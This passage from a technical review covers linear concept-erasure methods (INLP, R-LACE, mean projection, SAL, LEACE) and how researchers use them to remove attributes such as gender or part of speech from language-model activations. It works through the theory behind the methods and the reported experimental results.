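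For data with outliers, Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed replacing the mean with the Tukey median, a point chosen so that every flat cut through it leaves as many points as possible on each side. They proved that after this projection any linear classifier must mislabel at least n/(d + 1) points, where n is the size of the smaller class and d is the number of dimensions, and that no single projection can guarantee a much better rate. The bound is very weak at typical sizes. For 7,500 words per class in 300 dimensions, it guarantees only 25 mistakes out of 15,000. The Tukey median also takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, so they recommend the ordinary mean.

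### Spectral attribute removal

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, came to a similar method from the covariances. Their spectral attribute removal, or SAL, starts with the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ, which has a row for each coordinate of the vectors and a column for each label. A singular value decomposition, Σ_XZ = USVᵀ, then sorts the directions in the space by how strongly they covary with the labels. People normally use this decomposition to keep the strongest directions. SAL deletes the strongest k, which are the first k columns of U, and keeps the rest:

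x_new = x − UₖUₖᵀx

On GloVe, deleting one direction did not change a linear classifier's accuracy, but deleting two lowered it to 50.2 percent. This is odd because, with two classes, all the covariance between the vectors and the class labels lies along the difference in class means, so deleting one direction should be enough. The vectors may not have averaged to zero, in which case the strongest direction would mostly reflect the average word vector and the second would reflect the difference between the classes.

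SAL has the advantage of speed. Computing the projection for the BERT biographies took 0.35 seconds, compared with 35 minutes for INLP. It also kept more accuracy but removed less of the gap. With two directions deleted, SAL lowered profession accuracy from 80 to 78 percent and the gap from 0.21 to 0.09, and INLP lowered them to 69 percent and 0.06. (INLP's accuracy on this task varies from paper to paper, since it depends on the number of passes and the set-up, so the fair comparisons are the ones within a single paper.)

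A small gap between groups can also mean that a classifier is close to guessing and so treats everyone equally. Shao and colleagues trained classifiers to judge whether tweets were positive or negative, with the writer's dialect as the protected attribute. In the most skewed version of the data, African American English speakers wrote 80 percent of the positive tweets. INLP reduced the gap from 0.40 to 0.01, but accuracy fell from 72 to 52 percent, which is close to chance. SAL, removing two directions, kept accuracy at 72 percent and left a gap of 0.18. When only 5,000 tweets had dialect labels, INLP's accuracy fell from 76 to 57 percent even in the balanced version, while SAL's did not change.

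The biography results above all come from a profession classifier retrained after the edit. When Shao and colleagues gave edited vectors to the original classifier without retraining it, its accuracy fell, and it fell more with INLP's edit than with SAL's. This matters particularly for language models, because people who edit an activation in the middle of a model usually leave the later layers unchanged.

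### The methods side by side

INLP and R-LACE are closely related. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) proposes a more general editing method that includes R-LACE's objective as a special case and follows INLP's loop, with a gradient step in place of each projection. INLP, R-LACE and simpler methods differ more in what they guarantee. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) describes the linear erasure algorithms of Ravfogel and his coauthors as approximating a condition in which no linear classifier can predict the labels better than their proportions alone allow, so anyone using these algorithms has to check the result. Mean projection and SAL can meet the condition exactly, but only for the distribution used to compute the means and covariances.

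| Method | Objective | Directions removed | Optimization | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Delete the weights of the best current classifier | One per pass for two classes; 14 or more for gender in GloVe, about 100 in BERT | Train a classifier, project, repeat | Each deleted classifier is useless; a new one may still work |
| R-LACE | Maximize the loss of the best linear predictor | k, fixed in advance; 1 was enough for gender | Alternating gradient steps over the Fantope, then rounding to a projection | Exact for squared loss; none for logistic loss |
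| Mean projection | Make the class means equal | n − 1 for n classes | None; a direct formula | Linear guardedness, though outliers can leave accuracy above the majority rate |
| SAL | Delete the directions that covary most with the labels | k, up to the rank of Σ_XZ; 2 for gender in GloVe | One singular value decomposition | Linear guardedness if k covers every direction with nonzero covariance |

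## 2023: Least-squares erasure in closed form

By the end of 2022, researchers could hide gender from a linear classifier by deleting a single direction. But R-LACE needed a long optimization to find that direction, and nobody had worked out exactly what an edit must do to succeed. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues, including Ravfogel, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for linear erasure and a formula for the smallest edit that meets it. The formula uses only means and covariances, which a program can compute as the data streams in, so it doesn't require training a classifier.

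### Equivalent conditions

Let X be a random activation and Z its label, which can take k values. A linear predictor computes η(x) = b + Ax, with weight matrix A and constant b, and a loss function L(η, z) measures how bad that prediction is when the true label is z. The loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the individual predictions' losses. Squared loss, logistic loss and the hinge loss of a support vector machine are all convex.

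X linearly guards Z when no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, whichever convex loss we choose. Belrose and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to each of the following:

- Every class has the same mean: E[X | Z = z] = E[X] for all z.
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every label, so the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ is zero.
- Every linear score has the same average in every class, a condition they call statistical parity.

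The link between the first two is a short calculation. If Z_j is 1 for examples in class j and 0 for the rest, then

Cov(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j) · (E[X_i | Z = j] − E[X_i])

Since P(Z = j) is positive, the covariance is zero exactly when class j's mean for that coordinate equals the overall mean. The third condition follows because a linear score's average over a class equals its value at the class mean. The converse holds because each coordinate of X is a linear score.

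In fairness research, statistical parity usually means that a classifier selects the same share of each group. The version here is weaker because it compares only average scores. Suppose every woman scores 0, half the men score 1 and the other half score −1. Both groups average 0, but a cutoff of 0.5 selects half the men and none of the women.

### Why equal means are enough

The step from equal means to guardedness relies on Jensen's inequality, which states that the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average input. For example, if the right answer is 1 and a predictor outputs 0 half the time and 2 half the time, its average squared error is 1, while always outputting the average of those predictions would give an error of 0. Varying the predictions within a class therefore never lowers the average loss.

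Take any linear predictor η, any convex loss L and any class z. Then

E[L(η(X), z) | Z = z] ≥ L(E[η(X) | Z = z], z)

= L(b + A·E[X | Z = z], z)

= L(b + A·E[X], z)

The first line uses Jensen's inequality, the second uses the linearity of η, and the third uses the equal class means. The final expression is the loss of a predictor that outputs b + A·E[X] for every input. Averaging over the classes shows that η does no better than this constant predictor, and so no better than the best constant predictor.

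The guarantee holds only for convex losses and linear predictors. Accuracy is not a convex loss, so outliers can let a linear rule classify most points correctly even when the class means are equal. The second line of the proof generally fails for a nonlinear predictor, because its average output over a class generally differs from its output at the class mean. This is why measuring distance from the origin could separate the earlier cluster from its ring. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so the proof does not cover them.

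The converse is easiest to see with two classes, labeled 0 and 1. Let p be the share of examples labeled 1. Under logistic loss, the best constant prediction is a probability of p for everybody. If we start there and give the coordinates small weights, the expected loss changes at the rate

E[(p − Z)X] = p·E[X] − E[ZX] = −Cov(X, Z)

If any coordinate covaries with the label, a small weight of the right sign on that coordinate lowers the loss, so the constant prediction is not optimal. Belrose and colleagues prove the same for any number of classes. Making linear predictors no better than a constant under logistic loss alone therefore requires equal class means, and equal class means have the same effect under every other convex loss.

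The argument assumes that Z is a category. If Z is a quantity such as age, zero covariance still makes a constant the best linear predictor, but only under squared loss.

### What the edit has to delete

An affine edit has the form r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix. Adding a constant does not change a covariance, so

Cov(r(X), Z) = PΣ_XZ

The edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when P sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero (PΣ_XZ = 0). Column j is the difference between class j's mean and the overall mean, multiplied by the share of examples in class j. The columns add up to zero, so with k classes they span at most k − 1 dimensions. That is one dimension for a two-valued gender label and at most 27 for the 28 professions in the biographies dataset.

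Mean projection and SAL, with enough directions, meet this condition because they delete exactly these directions.

The condition determines what P deletes but not where P moves the points. In two dimensions, an orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest spot on one particular line, but another line may be closer to the data on average.

### Whiten, project, unwhiten

Belrose and colleagues choose the affine edit r(X) = PX + b that minimizes the mean squared change, E‖r(X) − X‖², subject to PΣ_XZ = 0. Moving the mean μ of X would increase the change without helping to erase anything, so the best constant is b = μ − Pμ, which keeps the mean in place.

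The squared change is a sum over coordinates, and each row of P affects only one of them, so the problem splits into one problem per coordinate. Each is a least-squares regression to find the linear combination of all the coordinates that is closest to X_i and has zero covariance with the label. The editor predicts the label from the activation by linear regression and subtracts the part of X_i that this prediction accounts for, which leaves a remainder that has zero covariance with the label.

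Whitening does this for all the coordinates at once. The whitening matrix is W = (Σ_XX^½)⁺, where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of the activation's coordinates and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, an inverse that ignores directions in which the data do not vary. After whitening, the data have a variance of 1 in every direction in which they do vary, and directions at right angles are uncorrelated. An ordinary orthogonal projection can then separate the part that covaries with the label from the rest. The full edit has three steps:

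1. Subtract the mean from x and multiply the result by W.
2. Find the component that lies in the span of the columns of WΣ_XZ, using the orthogonal projection Q onto that span.
3. Multiply this component by W⁺ to undo the whitening, and subtract it from the original x.

In one line, this is the LEACE formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

This edit erases the concept. Since P = I − W⁺QW and Q leaves the columns of WΣ_XZ unchanged, PΣ_XZ = Σ_XZ − W⁺WΣ_XZ = 0.

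Because each coordinate is solved separately, the solution stays the same even if the editor weights a change in one coordinate ten times as heavily as a change in another. LEACE minimizes the mean squared change under every such weighting, including weightings of combinations of coordinates, so the editor does not have to choose one.

With two classes and an invertible covariance matrix, the formula reduces to

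r(x) = x − s · (v·(x − μ)) / (v·s), where v = Σ_XX⁻¹s

Here s is the difference between the class means, and v points in the direction of the regression weights for the label. In the biography example, s points in the horizontal direction and v in the best probe's direction. LEACE uses v to determine how far to move each point and s to determine the direction in which to move it.

### A worked example

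Suppose the biographies again become activations of two numbers, but the second number is now a noisy measure of formality. The first is formality plus 1 for a woman or minus 1 for a man, and the second is formality plus some noise unrelated to either formality or gender. Half the biographies describe women, and formality and the noise each average zero with a variance of 1. The class means are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the covariance matrix is

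Σ_XX = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

The 2s are the variances of the two coordinates. The 1s are their covariance, which comes from the formality they share.

To erase gender, P has to send (1, 0) to zero, so its first column must be zero. Every suitable edit that keeps the mean in place therefore moves (x₁, x₂) to (a·x₂, c·x₂) for some numbers a and c. Its mean squared change is

E[(a·x₂ − x₁)²] + E[(c·x₂ − x₂)²] = (2a² − 2a + 2) + 2(c − 1)²

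Setting c = 1 removes the second term. The orthogonal projection has a = 0, which sends each point to (0, x₂) and gives a mean squared change of 2. The mean squared change is smallest, at 1.5, when a = ½. This is the LEACE edit, which sends each point to (x₂/2, x₂).

LEACE's oblique projection does better because x₂ helps predict x₁. Both edits delete x₁, but the orthogonal projection replaces it with zero, while LEACE replaces it with the best linear prediction from x₂, which is x₂/2. This prediction cannot reveal gender because x₂ is unrelated to gender.

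The three steps give the same answer. Whitening takes a woman's biography at (3, 2) to about (1.94, 0.94). Deleting the component that covaries with gender leaves (0.37, 1.37), and undoing the whitening gives (1, 2), which is 2 units from the original point. The orthogonal projection moves it 3 units. LEACE moves some other points further than the orthogonal projection does, such as a biography at (1, −2), which moves 2 units instead of 1. Such points are less common because the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together.

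LEACE and orthogonal deletion of the difference in means are the same edit when the coordinate along the class difference is uncorrelated with everything orthogonal to it. *MidSteer* (2026), a paper on steering generative models, proves a special case: orthogonally deleting a steering direction is exactly LEACE when the data have zero mean and identity covariance. When the coordinate along the class difference is correlated with the rest of the data, orthogonally deleting the difference in means still achieves linear guardedness, but it changes the data more than necessary.

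If every example's label is available during the edit, the change can be even smaller. Belrose and colleagues call this version Oracle LEACE. It regresses the activation on the true label instead of a predicted one and subtracts the result. In the example, it moves every woman's biography 1 unit to the left and every man's 1 unit to the right, so the mean squared change is 1. Ordinary LEACE needs labels only for fitting, so an editor can apply it to new text without knowing whom the text describes.

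Oblique projections can make a vector longer, which orthogonal projections never do. LEACE, for example, moves (0, 2) to (1, 2). When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, a procedure they call concept scrubbing, the activations at certain layers of some models grew until the output was no longer a valid number. They fixed this by blending LEACE with the orthogonal projection. Any blend of two matrices that satisfy PΣ_XZ = 0 also satisfies it, so the guarantee still holds.

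The cause of the growth is less clear, but it was presumably rounding errors or activations unlike the fitting data. LEACE cannot increase any coordinate's variance on the fitting data, because the part it removes from each coordinate is uncorrelated with what remains.

### When the smaller edit matters

In the example, a linear classifier can use only multiples of x₂, whether its input is (0, x₂) or (x₂/2, x₂). The two edits keep the same information, arranged differently. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves this in general. If two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without regularization (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either one, provided the loss has a unique minimum. For such a classifier, LEACE has no advantage over mean projection or full-rank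 SAL.

Where the erasure moves each point can matter when the classifier is retrained with a penalty, or when it is not retrained at all. Language models are usually not retrained after erasure, so their later layers remain fitted to unedited activations.

Holstege and colleagues tested this case by erasing gender stereotypes from the last layer of three Llama models, Meta's open language models. Each prompt mentioned a profession with two scores, one for how male it is by stereotype (high for "plumber", low for "nurse") and one for how male it is in fact (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). A good edit would stop the stereotype score from affecting the model's choice between "he" and "she" but leave the effect of the factual score unchanged. The table shows how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the odds of "he", so 1 means no effect.

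| Model | Score | No edit | SAL | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | Factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 |

LEACE and SAL, an orthogonal projection, both removed the effect of stereotypes and slightly reversed it. In all three models, LEACE preserved much more of the factual effect than SAL did, but it still lost more than half of that effect in Llama 3 8B. LEACE minimizes the size of the edit without considering how the model uses the activations, and a small edit can still remove something important.

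### The biographies test

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the biographies dataset, using activations from the last layer of BERT. They first measured how well a new logistic regression classifier could recover gender from the edited vectors. LEACE was the only method to reduce the classifier's accuracy to the majority rate with a small edit, though R-LACE came close. LEACE deleted one direction and ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE.

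They then measured how the edit affected the prediction of professions:

| Vectors | Profession classifier | Accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Trained on the original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | Not refitted | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE | Refitted to the edited vectors | 78.1% | 0.158 |

(The paper first describes the classifier in the middle row as fitted to the edited vectors. Its later mention of refitting makes sense only if that classifier came from the original ones.)

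Without refitting the classifier, LEACE reduces the gap between women and men by 58 percent and lowers accuracy by two points. It also reduces the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women from 0.867 to 0.392. After refitting, however, the gap is only 20 percent below its original level.

Both classifiers are linear and use the same edited vectors, so the guarantee applies equally to both and cannot explain the difference between 0.084 and 0.158. The difference probably arose because the original classifier relied on the deleted direction and could not adjust to its loss, while the refitted classifier could give more weight to other features that help predict professions, including some that work differently for women and men. The figure of 0.084 therefore describes one particular classifier with one of its inputs missing. A new classifier trained on the edited vectors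 should give a figure closer to 0.158, which is also fairer to compare with the earlier results for INLP and R-LACE, since those came from retrained classifiers.

Giving women and men equal average scores can even conflict with treating them equally within a profession. Suppose half the women and a tenth of the men in a dataset are nurses. A score that averages 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, regardless of gender, would average 0.5 for women and 0.1 for men. Linear guardedness rules out this gap, so a linear score that still separates nurses from others must give women and men in the same profession different average scores. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict arises whenever the erased attribute and the task are associated, as gender and profession are.

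The refit shows that when an edit lowers some measure of behavior, the drop may depend on everything downstream staying the same. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about predicting gender.

### Exact on the fitting data

The theorem holds exactly for the distribution whose means and covariances are used. Practitioners estimate these from a finite sample, so erasure makes the class means exactly equal on that sample but only roughly equal on new data.

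He and colleagues measured the difference on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos with labels such as "smiling". They ran the photos through four image models, each producing a vector of 768 numbers, and used LEACE to erase one attribute at a time. They scored the results by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example with the attribute scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. A linear probe trained and tested on the same data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5 every time. The construction guarantees this result, so it confirms that the code works but is not evidence about new photos. On photos of people who had not appeared in the fitting data, a linear classifier trained on other edited photos averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model.

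That is a small leak, and its size is roughly predictable. The edit deletes the direction of the estimated difference in means, which is slightly off in every coordinate, so a little of the true difference survives. In whitened coordinates, He and colleagues estimate its squared length as

(d − 1) / (n·p(1 − p))

where d is the number of coordinates, n the number of fitting examples and p the share of them that have the attribute. The strength of the original signal does not appear in the formula, provided the signal is large compared with the estimation error. What matters is the number of examples per coordinate.

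They also use this length to derive a ceiling for a linear classifier's AUROC, which is rough because it assumes bell-shaped classes and an attacker who knows the leftover direction exactly. For 768 coordinates and two classes of equal size, the ceiling is about 0.65 with 10,000 fitting examples and 0.55 with 100,000. The fitting sets for CelebA had roughly 90,000 photos each, so the measured leak is about as large as expected.

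Collections of photos or biographies can be this large, but researchers who study a behavior such as sycophancy often have to create their own examples. With 1,000 balanced examples and activations of 4,096 numbers, the same ceiling is above 0.99, which rules out almost nothing. Researchers with so few examples have to measure the leak directly, by training a probe on edited activations from one set of new examples and testing it on another.

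## 2021–2025: Deleting a concept to test whether a model uses it

A probe cannot show that a model relies on a concept, so researchers turned to erasure as a more direct test. If a model uses a concept, deleting it from the activations should make the model worse at its task. Researchers first tried this with grammar because linguists had already labeled every word in large collections of text with its grammatical role.

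### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. (A journal version of the paper followed in 2021.) Their method has four steps:

1. Run text through BERT and collect the activation of each word at a chosen layer.
2. Use INLP to erase a property, such as part of speech, from those activations.
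3. Pass the edited activations through the rest of the network.
4. Compare the resulting word predictions with BERT's usual ones.

A drop in accuracy proves little by itself, because almost any change to an activation lowers accuracy somewhat. Elazar and colleagues therefore added two controls. The first deletes the same number of random directions. If accuracy falls as much, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property. The second attaches the correct label to each edited activation and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label can account for the drop.

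"Amnesic Probing" erased six properties from BERT's last layer. In the main experiment, BERT could see every word and only had to reproduce it, which it did correctly 94 percent of the time before any erasure.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after INLP | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (subject, object and so on) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
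| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to the effect of erasure. A probe could identify the starts of phrases with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer, yet erasing this information very slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was only 0.085. The phrase-start result is better evidence, because with only six properties, only a very strong correlation could be distinguished from chance.

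Ranking the six properties by the size of the drop gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions deleted. Elazar and colleagues therefore warn against comparing properties. When the baseline is random deletion instead of the unedited model, the effect of deleting dependency labels shrinks from 87 points to 5, and fine-grained part of speech has the largest effect, at 44 points.

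The kinds of mistakes BERT made are more informative. When it had to predict hidden words, erasing coarse part of speech lowered its accuracy from 82 to 17 percent on determiners such as "the" and from 78 to 4 percent on conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. In many places BERT predicted a noun or verb where a grammatical word belonged, such as "rotate" for "and". A model that had lost information about which part of speech fits a gap would make this sort of mistake. There is no obvious reason why general damage to the model would affect nouns so much less than determiners and conjunctions.

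### Repeating the test with a smaller edit

INLP had deleted up to 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, so it was hard to say how much of the damage came from losing the property. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with 18 coarse tags and unmasked words. They edited one layer at a time and let the later layers run as usual. After twenty rounds of INLP had removed 360 dimensions, a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed all the linear information about the tags by deleting 17 dimensions.

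The two methods also had their largest effects at different layers. INLP did the most harm at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11. The INLP peak may only show where BERT is most sensitive to losing almost half its dimensions, not that part of speech matters most in the middle of the network. The random control could not distinguish between these explanations because it removed 18 dimensions, which matched LEACE but not INLP.

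The correction applies to that INLP curve more than to the original study. Elazar and colleagues had plotted the difference between INLP and deleting the same number of random directions. For visible words, they too found that coarse part of speech had its largest effect, 41 points, at layer 11. For hidden words, the effect was largest around layer 3 and at layer 12. The layer where BERT seems to use part of speech therefore depends on the task as well as the erasure method.

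In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the last-layer experiment for three of the six properties, again using BERT. They report a single run. The table gives word accuracy, which was 94.1 percent before any edit.

| Edit | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
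| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random, as many directions as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Random, as many as mean projection | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random, as many as LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

Random deletion did more harm than INLP for two of the three properties, so Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot establish that BERT uses them. Mean projection and LEACE passed the same test for all three.

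The random control was unfair to INLP, however. For dependency labels, it deleted 779 random directions from activations with 768 coordinates, which leaves nothing. INLP's own directions overlap, so it deleted less. In the version with hidden words, deleting 738 INLP directions lowered the rank of the activations by only 425. An accuracy of 4.7 percent is presumably what BERT scores when its last layer is blank, and no erasure method could be expected to lower it further. The failed control shows only that the INLP experiment is uninformative about whether BERT uses dependency labels.

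The methods also give very different estimates of how much BERT depends on those labels. Erasing them lowered BERT's score by 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Mean projection and LEACE give the same linear guarantee, but LEACE changes the activations less, so the size of the drop depends on more than the guarantee.

Returning the labels and retraining the output layer raised accuracy to about 97 percent after mean projection or LEACE. After INLP, it reached 87 percent for dependency labels and 92 percent for fine-grained part of speech. Accuracy can exceed the original 94 percent because a correct label also gives information about the word. Elazar and colleagues found that this information adds three to four points even when nothing has been erased, so 97 percent is nearly a full recovery.

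### Concept scrubbing

Later layers can rebuild a concept that was erased from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on the later layers lost 6 to 13 points of accuracy on visible words. When they erased it from a higher layer, the probes lost 17 to 46 points. A small effect at an early layer could therefore mean either that BERT does not use the concept there or that it recovers the concept afterwards. Similarly, the effect may peak at layer 11 because BERT relies on the concept most there, or because hardly any layers remain to recover it.

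Erasing the concept at every layer avoids this problem, at least for linear information. INLP is too destructive for the purpose, and according to Belrose and colleagues a model's output collapses into gibberish when INLP edits several of its layers. They developed concept scrubbing, which uses LEACE instead:

1. Collect the activations that enter the first layer, with their labels, and fit LEACE to them.
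2. Apply the edit immediately and run the layer on the edited activations.
3. Take the output as the input to the next layer, fit a new LEACE edit to it, and continue to the last layer.

The result is one edit per layer, and all of them operate together whenever the model runs.

Fitting every edit on the unedited model may fail to erase the concept, though it would be simpler. An edit to the input of layer 5 changes the class means at layer 6, so a layer 6 edit fitted to the old means can miss part of the difference between the new ones. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024), which uses concept scrubbing to remove speakers' gender from speech-recognition models, gives the same reason for working through the layers in order.

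Saving each layer's activations for sequential fitting required up to 500 gigabytes of storage in these experiments. Recomputing them from the start each time avoids this, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from three LLaMA models and four models from Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. They used about 4 million tokens to fit the edits and another 4 million to test them, and labeled parts of speech with an automatic tagger. They measured performance in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The last column below shows the score of a baseline that predicts tokens from their overall frequency and ignores context.

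| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

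They take the results as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. They also point out that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the effect. In LLaMA 7B, scrubbing raised the loss by 1.04 bits per byte with LEACE and 2.55 with SAL, though both methods block the same linear classifiers. SAL makes larger edits, and unlike LEACE, it has no constant term to keep the average activation unchanged.

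The last column gives a reason for caution about the Pythia results. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still have information about which tokens are common, so it should beat the frequency baseline. With LEACE, three of the four Pythia models do worse than the baseline, and with SAL all seven models do. In these cases, erasure must have damaged something besides part-of-speech information. The LLaMA models with LEACE still do much better than the baseline, so their scores are more believable as a measure of reliance on part of speech.

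Random erasure is also a weaker control than it appears, because it matches LEACE only in the number of dimensions removed. On average, 17 random dimensions out of LLaMA 7B's 4,096 contain only 0.4 percent of the variance. The part-of-speech directions that LEACE removes may contain far more, in which case LEACE changes the activations much more than random erasure does. A stricter control would also match the size of the change.

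*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a control of this kind, random erasure matched for energy, in an experiment on BERT. It measures how much LEACE shrinks the distance between the activations of paired sentences that differ only minimally. Erasing negation at layer 11 shrank the distance by 9.9 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for the random control. Erasing entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) at layer 3 had almost no effect. The erasures were less specific than these figures suggest, because they failed three of eleven checks on whether they affected only the intended concept.

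### Narrower concepts

Every word has a part of speech, so scrubbing part-of-speech information disturbs nearly everything a language model does. Belrose and colleagues called for experiments that scrub much narrower concepts and measure whether the network's behavior changes as expected.

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, came close to this. They trained small transformers from scratch to translate artificial English sentences into Japanese or convert them into logical formulas. In training, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam." In one test, such phrases modified indirect objects instead, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat." The translation model got 47 percent of these sentences exactly right. By switching off some of its weights,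 they found a subnetwork that got 91 percent right.

Kumon and Yanaka then scrubbed phrase boundaries from the subnetwork, either everywhere or only around modified indirect objects. If the subnetwork had learned the general grammatical rule, even the narrow edit should have reduced its accuracy on the new sentences to zero. Scrubbing all the boundaries nearly did so, but the narrow edit had a much smaller effect. They conclude that the subnetwork can also handle these sentences without relying on the grammatical structure.

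A second test used sentences with modified subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup"). Scrubbing the boundaries around modified subjects hurt the subnetwork's accuracy almost as much as scrubbing all boundaries. Scrubbing those around modified direct objects made it considerably more accurate, especially at producing logical formulas. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the subnetwork had relied too heavily on the direct-object pattern it saw in training. General damage is unlikely to improve accuracy, so this is some of the best evidence that scrubbing can have a specific effect on behavior.

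They also tested word-by-word translation of content words, which should not need syntax. A new linear classifier got all the content words in a sentence right 90.1 percent of the time before scrubbing and 88.8 percent after scrubbing removed the phrase boundaries. For the two subnetworks, the score fell by four and seven points, so the edit did some harm.

Kumon and Yanaka's check that scrubbing removed the grammar is weaker. After scrubbing, linear probes almost never labeled every word in a sentence correctly. But a probe can get most words right and still fail that test, and a linear probe cannot detect nonlinear information. When the narrow edit leaves accuracy high, the subnetwork may be using a different solution, as they argue, or nonlinear information about the same grammar that the edit left behind. The models were also tiny, with three encoder and three decoder layers and a vocabulary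 of under 800 words.

### Deleting a value or changing it

Researchers have extended the method to newer models and to concepts less tied to grammar. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses LEACE to erase the concept of being politically inclined. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of model predictions, evaluates LEACE and other methods on models including Qwen2.5-1.5B. It defines a concept's effect as the difference between the model's predictions before and after erasure, and it applies LEACE only to a disease-detection task in which a label of 0 means that a symptom is absent.

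After LEACE erases a symptom, the average activation is the same for patients with and without it. This is closer to representing "symptom unknown" than "symptom absent", and the model may never have produced such an activation in training. Many researchers therefore prefer to change a concept's value, for example from singular to plural, and see whether the output changes to match.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared deleting a concept with changing its value. They tested BERT on sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where it should give "locks" a higher probability than "lock". They scored each edit with probes trained on unedited activations. A complete deletion should leave the probe for the subject's number at 50–50, and a complete change should make it assign all the probability to the new value. Either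 kind of edit, if selective, should not affect the output of the probe for the number of "keys". Methods that changed the value were more complete, and more reliable overall, than the deletion methods INLP and R-LACE at every layer.

Canby and colleagues test the edit with a probe trained before it, although a retrained probe might find information that the old one misses. They want to know what the existing model uses, and its later layers have not adapted to the edit either. But their completeness measure sets a stricter standard than linear erasure is designed to meet. Suppose that after an edit the probe confidently answers "plural" for half the singular subjects and half the plural ones. Its answers contain no information about the true number, so the erasure has worked, yet the deletion scores zero for completeness. The low score still matters for interpreting behavior, because BERT's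 later layers may also treat many singular subjects as plural. The experiment would then show how BERT behaves with wrong information about number, when the aim was to see how it behaves with none.

Changing a concept's value can control a model's output without testing whether the model uses the concept. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) edit an activation by following the gradient that raises the score of one word, such as "are", relative to another, such as "is". On subject–verb agreement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their method scored 0.87 for reliability, compared with 0.77 for a method based on linear classifiers. They usually edit the final layer, where the gradient is just the difference between the output weights for the two words. Such an edit would change the verb even in a model that ignored the subject's number.

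## 2022–2026: What later nonlinear layers can recover

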